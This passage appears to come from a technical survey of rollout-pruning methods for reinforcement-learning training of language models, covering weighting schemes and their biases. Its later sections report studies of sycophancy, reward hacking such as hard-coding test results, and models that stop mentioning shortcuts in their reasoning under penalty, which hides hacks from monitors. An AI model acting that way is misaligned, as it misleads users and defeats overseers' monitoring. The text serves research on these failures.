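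In five comparisons with ordinary training, Xu and colleagues report gains of 2.30 to 2.99 points in average accuracy across six benchmarks, nearly all of them in mathematics. Training ran up to 1.7 times as fast, and more than half of the time saved was in the steps after generation. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, generation time fell from 107 to 73 seconds, and time for everything else fell from 81 to 40.

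ARROL's accuracy gains depend heavily on a few problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the 2.87-point gain comes from solving five more AIME problems, where a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. On the three larger benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% with both ARROL and ordinary GRPO, which finishes every generation, while random pruning lowered the average to 45.9%. A small Llama model did gain on these benchmarks, scoring 12.5% with ARROL, 9.9% with GRPO and 9.4% with random pruning.

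ARROL's published algorithm gives every surviving rollout the same weight in the update. Adding weights to correct for the stopped rollouts would be easy, since every survival probability is known and none is zero. But the weights would undo the balancing, because the update would on average equal that of the full group. ARROL changes the mix of right and wrong answers on purpose. Without weights, though, it has no protection against the quality head's mistakes. If the head scores some kind of correct answer too low on hard prompts, those answers survive less often and nothing in the update compensates.

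### DUET: finishing one in twenty

*DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does use weights. Its stopping rule searches the text for an *answer marker*, such as a completed answer box in mathematics or the end of a code block in programming, and doesn't estimate value. Soon after a marker appears, the software ends the output and gives the rollout a weight of 1. This assumes that the model wouldn't have changed its answer later.

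DUET flags a rollout if it still has no marker 150 tokens past the 80th percentile of recent output lengths. By default, it stops 95% of flagged rollouts and leaves them out of the update. The other 5%, chosen at random, run until they finish or reach the length cap, and get a weight of 20 in the update. DUET also varies the number of rollouts per prompt, from 1 to 32 in some runs, with more for prompts whose rollouts contribute very different gradients and fewer for prompts with long outputs.

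In the main test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with DUET scored 61.6% on MATH-500, compared with 56.8% for GRPO, and trained 1.62 times as fast. With half the rollout budget, it scored 62.1% and trained 2.51 times as fast as GRPO. These figures come from the best checkpoint of a single run. Averaged over three runs and measured at the end of training, DUET scored 61.9% with the full budget and 60.1% with half, compared with 58.4% for GRPO. It trained 1.38 times as fast as GRPO with the full budget and 2.09 times as fast with half.

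The weights probably don't explain these gains, because there is no obvious reason why a noisier copy of GRPO's update would beat GRPO. The paper doesn't test the stopping rule without the weights, so the weights' effect is unknown. As the share of flagged rollouts allowed to finish rose from 1% to 20%, MATH-500 accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points and the speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.94. Part of the gain may come from a deliberate departure from GRPO. DUET gives extra weight to rollouts from prompts with few rollouts but doesn't reduce the weight of rollouts from prompts with many, so prompts with many rollouts count for more.

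The correction is also incomplete because DUET computes each advantage from the whole group, including stopped rollouts, which normally have no answer and so count as failures. Hu and colleagues replayed 253,232 rollouts to measure the effect. In groups with at least one stopped rollout, it lowered the mean reward by 0.17 and made the advantages of the kept rollouts 14% too large. The relative difference between the batch updates and those from the full groups was 37%. If the replay graded completed versions of the stopped rollouts, about a sixth of all rollouts in these groups would have succeeded had DUET not stopped them.

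### A rerun of ARROL by its competitors

Hu and colleagues also tested ARROL. On MATH-500, it beat GRPO with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model (58.4% against 56.8%) but not with the 4-billion-parameter one (73.9% against 74.5%). On GPQA-Diamond, which tests science rather than the mathematics used in training, it scored below GRPO with both the smaller model (26.7% against 28.8%) and the larger one (34.5% against 38.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that pruning at a fixed point reduces the model's ability outside mathematics in a way that is easy to miss.

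That conclusion needs better evidence. With four answers to each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, these differences have a standard error of up to 2.4 points from sampling alone. The gain on MATH-500 is also uncertain, because over three runs ARROL finished at about 58%, slightly below GRPO's 58.4%.

The rerun also hardly tested pruning. Hu and colleagues let every rollout finish and then left the pruned ones out of the update. They report that about 8% of rollouts reached the 512-token check, so ARROL could remove very few. That figure is hard to reconcile with the median output of 511 tokens they give for a GRPO-trained model. They wrote their own version of ARROL because they found no released code, although the ARROL paper links to some. They tested only small models, and ARROL was a rival to their own method.

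### Methods that drop data after generation

Some methods have similar names and use the same weights but save much less generation, or none. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents DPPO, which prunes at two points. Before generation, it randomly skips some prompts from the half whose rollouts had the smallest average advantages when last sampled. After generation, it randomly drops some of the rollouts whose advantages are no larger than the group's average. It gives the remaining prompts and rollouts inverse-probability weights. Only skipping prompts saves generation, because DPPO drops rollouts after the model has written them and the checker has graded them.

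With a 4-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, dropping half of the eligible rollouts made training 1.24 times as fast, and skipping half of the eligible prompts made it 1.34 times as fast. Raising both shares to 90% made it 2.37 times as fast, with an average accuracy of 36.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 33.4% for GRPO. As with DUET, unbiasedness can't explain the higher accuracy, because an unbiased update is the same as GRPO's on average. The accuracy averages are also doubtful, because all eight AIME figures are identical for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests an error in the table.

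The prefix-sampling methods in *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) cut each finished rollout at a random point and train only on the text before the cut. They weight each remaining token by one over the probability of keeping it. If every cutting point is equally likely, a token halfway through a 1,000-token output gets a weight of about 2, but the last token gets a weight of 1,000. Hwang and Kim limit the noise from these large weights by keeping more of the tokens where the final reward is still uncertain.

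Sang and colleagues, whose framework is called NAT, report that random cutting reduced peak memory by 18% and the time spent processing rollouts for the update by 29% with an 8-billion-parameter model. They explain that always keeping the first half is worse because the later tokens would never enter the update, so the model would never learn from the steps where it checks its work and writes its answer.

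Neither method reduces how much the model generates. Stopping the rollout itself at the cut wouldn't work, because the update needs the final reward, which an unfinished rollout would never get.

| Method | What it drops | When | Saves generation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARROL | Rollouts | At 512 tokens | Yes | No |
| DUET | Long rollouts with no answer marker | During generation | Yes | Yes |
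| DPPO, prompts | Prompts with small past advantages | Before generation | Yes | Yes |
| DPPO, rollouts | Rollouts with small advantages | After grading | No | Yes |
| NAT and PS-PPO | Ends of rollouts | After grading | No | Yes |

### Why a group comparison needs both rollouts

The two-line proof assumes that *z*ᵢ is a fixed number. This is true when DPPO drops finished rollouts, because it has already computed every advantage from the full group. But if a rule stops rollouts *during* generation, a rollout's advantage depends on which others finish.

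Let *r*ᵢ be the reward of rollout *i*, and *s*ᵢ the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction that makes the rollout more likely. Without the division by the standard deviation, the GRPO update for a group of *G* is proportional to the sum of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)*s*ᵢ, where *r̄* is the mean reward. Multiplying out the brackets gives

Σ over pairs (rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) = G Σ rᵢsᵢ − (Σ rᵢ)(Σ sᵢ) = G Σ (rᵢ − r̄)sᵢ.

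The update is therefore a sum of comparisons between pairs of rollouts. When rewards are 0 or 1, pairs with equal rewards drop out, and each remaining pair compares a right answer with a wrong one. *PAIR* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) builds a pruning method on this identity. The paper's authorship is unconfirmed, so its experiments deserve little weight, but the algebra does not depend on them.

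A comparison between two rollouts is available only if both finish, so it has to be weighted by one over the probability that both finish. If the draws are independent, that probability is *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, the product of the two rollouts' probabilities of finishing. Suppose a group has one right rollout that always finishes and one wrong rollout that finishes 10% of the time. In the full group, their advantages would be +½ and −½. When the wrong one is stopped, the right one has nothing to be compared with, so its advantage is zero. Weighting each rollout by one over its own probability of finishing gives the wrong one the correct average of 0.1 × 10 × (−½) = −½, but gives the right one only 0.1 × 1 × ½ = 0.05 instead of ½. Weighting both by 10 when both finish gives each the correct average.

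If the running example were a single GRPO group, it would contain 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong rollout. In about two-thirds of these pairs, the rule flags exactly one rollout, so with a 10% continuation probability the pair gets a weight of 10. In 7,275 pairs, the rule flags both rollouts, so each pair appears 1% of the time and gets a weight of 100.

Rules that keep a fixed number of rollouts need more care because their draws aren't independent. If a rule keeps 2 of 8 at random, each rollout has a 25% chance of finishing, but a given pair has only a 1 in 28 chance of finishing together, compared with 1 in 16 if the draws were independent. If the rule keeps just one, each rollout still has a chance of finishing, but no two can finish together, so the comparisons between them can't be recovered.

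Developers can avoid pairs by comparing each reward with a fixed baseline, such as the prompt's success rate in earlier training. One weight per rollout is then enough, and DUET's proof makes an assumption of this kind. They can also compare each reward with the weighted average reward of the *other* rollouts,

Σ over j ≠ i of Jⱼrⱼ/pⱼ, divided by G − 1.

If the draws are independent, this matches the full-group update on average, up to a constant factor. A finished rollout also still contributes to the update when the others in its group are stopped. But the weighted average used as the baseline can exceed 1. In a group of 8, a single flagged success with a weight of 10 raises the baseline for the others to at least 10/7, so any other correct rollout in that batch gets a negative advantage.

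### Labels for the value estimate

Pruning also removes the data that would correct the value estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of success for the 75 flagged unusual prefixes is 3%, but the true chance is 12%. If the rule always stops them, there are no outcomes to show that the estimate is too low, so retraining doesn't correct it. Labelling the stopped generations as failures would be worse, because the false labels would appear to confirm the low estimate.

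The random continuations that correct the training update can also correct the estimate. At a 10% continuation probability, 7 or 8 of the 75 finish in each batch. After ten batches, about 75 have finished and about 9 of those have succeeded. The 95% interval for that success rate is about 6% to 22%, which rules out 3%. The finished generations can also be used to measure the false-futility rate and recalibrate the threshold.

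The labels may need weights too. In the example, half of all prefixes are flagged, but only 50 of the 550 that finish are, so a small probe would fit flagged prefixes less closely than the rest. Weighting each label by 1/*p* restores the flagged prefixes' share. A sufficiently flexible estimator with enough data wouldn't need the weights. The random draw depends only on the prefix, so the generations that finish from a given prefix are a fair sample of all generations from it.

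ARROL trains its quality head only on surviving rollouts, without weighting them. The effect is limited because survival depends only on a rollout's score, so the survivors in each score bin succeed about as often as the stopped rollouts would have, and because every bin keeps some rollouts.

DUET has a bigger problem because it sets its length cutoff from recent kept rollouts without weighting them. The stopping rule has already removed most of the long rollouts without an answer, so the kept ones are shorter on average than a full sample, and the cutoff can drift down. The extra 150 tokens slow this drift. Counting each randomly continued rollout 20 times when setting the cutoff would remove this source of drift. DUET's outputs did become much shorter, with a median of about 330 tokens compared with 511 for GRPO, although Hu and colleagues attribute this to the stopping rule itself and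 to their preference for prompts with short outputs.

### Where clipping and normalisation break exactness

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the software computes the standard deviation from the finished rollouts, it varies with the random draws, and dividing by it biases the update even when the weighted sum being divided is right on average. Developers can leave out the division or use a value from earlier training. DUET also divides its loss by the number of tokens it kept, which causes the same kind of bias, but this bias shrinks as batches grow.

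GRPO's objective also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, to limit how far one update can move the model. Zhu and colleagues leave clipping out of the proof for DPPO, saying it is rarely active. But even with clipping, the weighted sum matches the full group's clipped objective on average if the advantages are fixed, because the weight multiplies the whole clipped term. Sang and colleagues prove this for tokens. The match is exact only for the first step on each batch, because later steps start from a model that already depends on which rollouts finished.

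Limits on the weights do more damage because they apply when a flagged success has finished. If developers in the running example cap the weights at 5, the flagged successes count for 7.5 on average instead of 15. Training software often also caps the size of the whole gradient, which can shrink the same rare contributions. When Sang and colleagues lowered the probability of including each token past the point where this cap was active most of the time, training became unstable.

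## Effects on honesty and other conduct

Pruning can unintentionally change conduct that has little to do with solving problems, such as whether a model admits doubt, flatters the user or mentions that it is taking a shortcut. If pruning keeps outputs with some trait more often than outputs without it, a model that learns from the remaining outputs will tend to show that trait more often.

### Traits that go along with the score

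Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 generations in the running example contain a remark that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not certain this step holds". Of these 400, 100 would succeed, compared with 200 of the other 600. The rule still discards 15 successes, but 10 of them are among the 100 successes with such a remark.

| | Admit doubt | Don't | Share admitting doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generations | 400 | 600 | 40% |
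| Successes before pruning | 100 | 200 | 33.3% |
| Successes after pruning | 90 | 195 | 31.6% |

Successful generations that express doubt are as correct as the others, but only 90% of them survive pruning, compared with 97.5% of the others. One round of pruning lowers their share of successes by less than 2 percentage points. Ten rounds would lower it to about 18% if each model exactly copied the surviving successes.

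The larger drop, from 40% to 33%, happens before any pruning. The model in this example admits doubt more often when it is going to fail, as an honest model should, so any method that reinforces correct answers also reinforces confident ones. Better value estimates wouldn't help, because a prefix that admits doubt is less likely to succeed here and even a perfect estimate would score it lower. GRPO gives some protection because it compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. If the model admits doubt in every attempt at a hard problem and in no attempt at an easy one, admitting doubt doesn't put any rollout at a disadvantage.

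Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for language models. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The new average of *s* equals the old model's average of ω*s*, and ω itself averages 1, so

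change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

In the table, ω is 0.90/0.95 for successes that admit doubt and 0.975/0.95 for the others. The covariance is −1.75 percentage points, the drop from 33.3% to 31.6%. A second term covers traits whose measurement changes along with the model, such as a pattern of internal activity. The equation is true by definition, so it can't forecast anything by itself. All the uncertainty is in how an update changes the probabilities.

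Soubki and colleagues first applied it to a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality, but answers could also have a trait that correlated with that quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If no answer had the trait, it stayed absent because training had no examples of it to reinforce.

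Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is harder to interpret. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model didn't learn to follow them. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion. At 75% and 90%, two of three runs did.

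The reward directly favoured this trait, because following a suggestion that is usually right produces correct answers, although the researchers present it as a trait that spread without being targeted. In the example above, admitting doubt accompanies failure but doesn't cause it. In another experiment, which is closer to that case, the researchers tracked 15 patterns of internal activity in a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 steps of training on grade-school mathematics. Patterns that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew stronger, those that correlated negatively generally grew weaker, and the neutral ones stayed roughly level.

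These experiments measured how traits change under reward, without any pruning. The idea that a value estimate would score admitted doubt too low is an inference, though a plausible one for rules that rely on token confidence. ARROL's developers found that this confidence tends to be low where a model reconsiders its work. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and developers could try treating a pruning rule as one of those pressures.

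### Selection by a reward model

There is more direct evidence about what happens when a separate model chooses which outputs to train on. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained each of them to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in a test, for example by hard-coding the expected results.
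- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation* here means judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as whether they mention the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy* here means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

Each model then wrote several responses to each prompt in a new set. The researchers scored the responses with an independently trained reward model and fine-tuned the misbehaving model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. They repeated this with five random seeds, which gave 20 runs for each kind of misbehaviour. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on one unselected response per prompt. The table shows how many runs reduced the misbehaviour and the average change in its rate, in percentage points.

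| Misbehaviour | Runs reduced, with selection | Average change | Runs reduced, no selection | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

With selection, the only strong result is for sycophancy. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 18 would happen about 4 times in 10,000. Africa and Mani treat the falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment as only suggestive.

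The case for selection is weaker than that figure suggests, because the first three rows look almost the same in the control, which had no reward model. The falls in reward hacking and emergent misalignment therefore probably came from training a model on its own outputs. Only sycophancy moved in different directions with and without the reward model, and the difference between 2 runs in 20 and 6 in 20 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24 by Fisher's exact test). The control also used each model's most likely response instead of a random sample, which may have affected the result.

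Africa and Mani's other experiments add some support. Across seven methods that train a model to be consistent with itself, several of which select among responses, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs. But the effect depended heavily on the starting model. For five of these methods, average sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a Llama model without instruction training and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version. The effect on reward hacking changed direction with model size. The same five methods raised reward hacking in all ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, by 23 points on average.

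They also prove that picking the highest-scoring response reduces misbehaviour if misbehaviour becomes less common as the score rises. If it stays equally common or becomes more common, picking the highest-scoring response can't reduce it, and picking from more responses may increase it but can't reduce it. The same argument applies to a single check that discards everything below a threshold.

In most of their experiments, the rate of misbehaviour hardly varied with the score. In one example, it ranged from 47% to 56% between the highest- and lowest-scoring tenths of the responses. If the rate changed evenly with the score, discarding the lower-scoring half would change it by only about 2.5 points. They conclude that most of the effects came from the change in the training text as a whole rather than from selection. Developers can run the same check on a pruning rule before training by letting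 a random sample of generations finish, sorting them by value estimate and counting how often each trait appears at each level.

In this kind of selection, the reward model scores the whole response, including the sentence that agrees with the user, while a pruning rule at 512 tokens may act before the model has written that sentence. Reward models usually learn from people's preferences, which may favor agreement, whereas most of the value estimates described earlier learn from correct answers. In mathematics and coding, a checker also grades the responses that aren't pruned, so one that confirms a wrong answer gets no reward. The sycophancy result is therefore most relevant to open-ended tasks, where a pruning rule would have to rely on a preference-based score and no checker would catch its mistakes.

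### Shorter reasoning under process scores

A score that is good for choosing between solutions can have side effects when a model trains to maximise it. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes such effects in an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with images. The researchers trained it with ordinary GRPO and with two variants that added scores from a process reward model. One variant added the average step score to the reward for the final answer, and the other rewarded each step separately.

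Both variants ended with lower accuracy than ordinary GRPO on 500 test problems. Their responses became shorter and contained fewer steps, and the researchers describe "more passive reasoning" that relied on familiar patterns and simple heuristics.

They blame the labels used to train the reward model. In a solution that ends wrong, the steps after the first error rarely lead to a right answer, so late steps get mostly negative labels. The reward model then gives low scores to late steps in general, and the model being trained can avoid those scores by writing fewer steps.

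The reward model remained good at picking the best of several solutions throughout training. The researchers therefore stopped adding its scores to the reward and used them only to detect sharp drops between steps. A correct answer with such a drop earned a somewhat smaller reward. This version beat ordinary GRPO.

This suggests that, for pruning, ranking rollouts at the same length is safer than applying one threshold along the whole output. If scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, a fixed threshold discards long solutions more often, including careful ones. This is an inference from an experiment on rewards, and the pressure from pruning is probably weaker because, unlike a reward, a threshold doesn't favour higher scores among those already above it.

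Shorter work isn't always worse. The coding agent that Yao and colleagues trained on predicted rewards also wrote shorter rollouts, but it solved at least as many issues.

### Scoring what the model writes

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, often with the help of other models, to catch misbehaviour. A rule that stops generations early can make the reasoning less informative if its value estimate takes that reasoning as input. Suppose 100 generations take a forbidden shortcut, and the reasoning mentions it in 80 of them. If the rule discards half of those 80 and none of the other 20, 60 shortcuts remain, and a third of them are unmentioned, up from a fifth. This can happen without the model planning to conceal anything, because the rule is more likely to discard generations that mention the shortcut.

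Google has described a case in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning had a similar effect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning, and give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The training run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

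Open talk of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that tend to indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. The number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so it must also have used fewer suspicious words when it mentioned a hack.

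In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, such terms stayed about as frequent throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway. An older OpenAI experiment had a similar result. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but didn't end it, and talk of cheating disappeared from the reasoning.

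These experiments used penalties, and the result would carry over to pruning only if the estimate scored a shortcut lower when the reasoning mentions it. An estimate trained on whether outputs pass a test would probably give a high score to a shortcut that passes, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. Pruning would then favour shortcuts, but it would not favour leaving them out of the reasoning. The risk that the model leaves them out is greater when developers add a score for suspicious reasoning, or when the estimate is trained on labels that treat shortcuts as failures.

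Discarded rollouts would also have to affect training. ESPO gives them a reward of −1, which comes close to penalizing whatever the model had written by then. A method that ignores discarded rollouts only removes the candid examples from the data, which should have a weaker effect. Inverse-probability weights would remove this pressure on average.

Finally, the model's reasoning has to be able to change without its conduct changing too. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that leading models have little control over what they write in their reasoning. But in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. Cheng adds that Gemini models generally have more of it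 than OpenAI's, so Google's result may not be typical. However, selection can work without deliberate control if some silent shortcuts already exist, and in Google's run about one in nine was silent from the start.

### Stopping harmful outputs early

The same selection could be useful if developers want to remove the trait. While a model is in use, stopping a harmful output partway means the user sees less of it, and may keep an agent from deleting a file or sending a message. Davidov and colleagues tested their stopping rule on mathematics and on avoiding toxic text, and report that it improved on existing methods. Mistakes also do less damage here than in training. Losing a harmless answer usually means one retry, and if the outputs never become training data, the rule can't change the model.

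Early stopping could prevent a model from being rewarded for harmful work during training. A coding agent that disables a failing test may pass the final check, and GRPO would then reinforce what it did. Discarding the rollout removes that reinforcement, so the harmful trait should become rarer according to the survivor formula.

But filtering often works worse than the formula suggests. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits in a Gemini model fine-tuned on example outputs: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the outputs with another model's removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts from the data did not. Dropping them may fail because the remaining outputs contain mild versions of the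 trait that a filter can't detect, or because outputs can pass on a trait of the model that wrote them even when their content is unrelated to it.

Outputs that survive pruning come from the same model as the discarded ones, so they could pass on the trait in the same way. This also weakens the earlier argument about honesty, since a model might keep admitting doubt even if a rule discarded many of the outputs where it did. The survivor formula gives the exact new mix of training data, but how the model generalises from it has to be measured.

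Developers who prune harmful outputs during training need a way to count those that remain without relying on the reasoning text. Google could detect the rise in silent hacking because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Developers using a pruning rule would similarly need to check what a random sample of the surviving outputs did and compare that with what the reasoning in those outputs mentioned.
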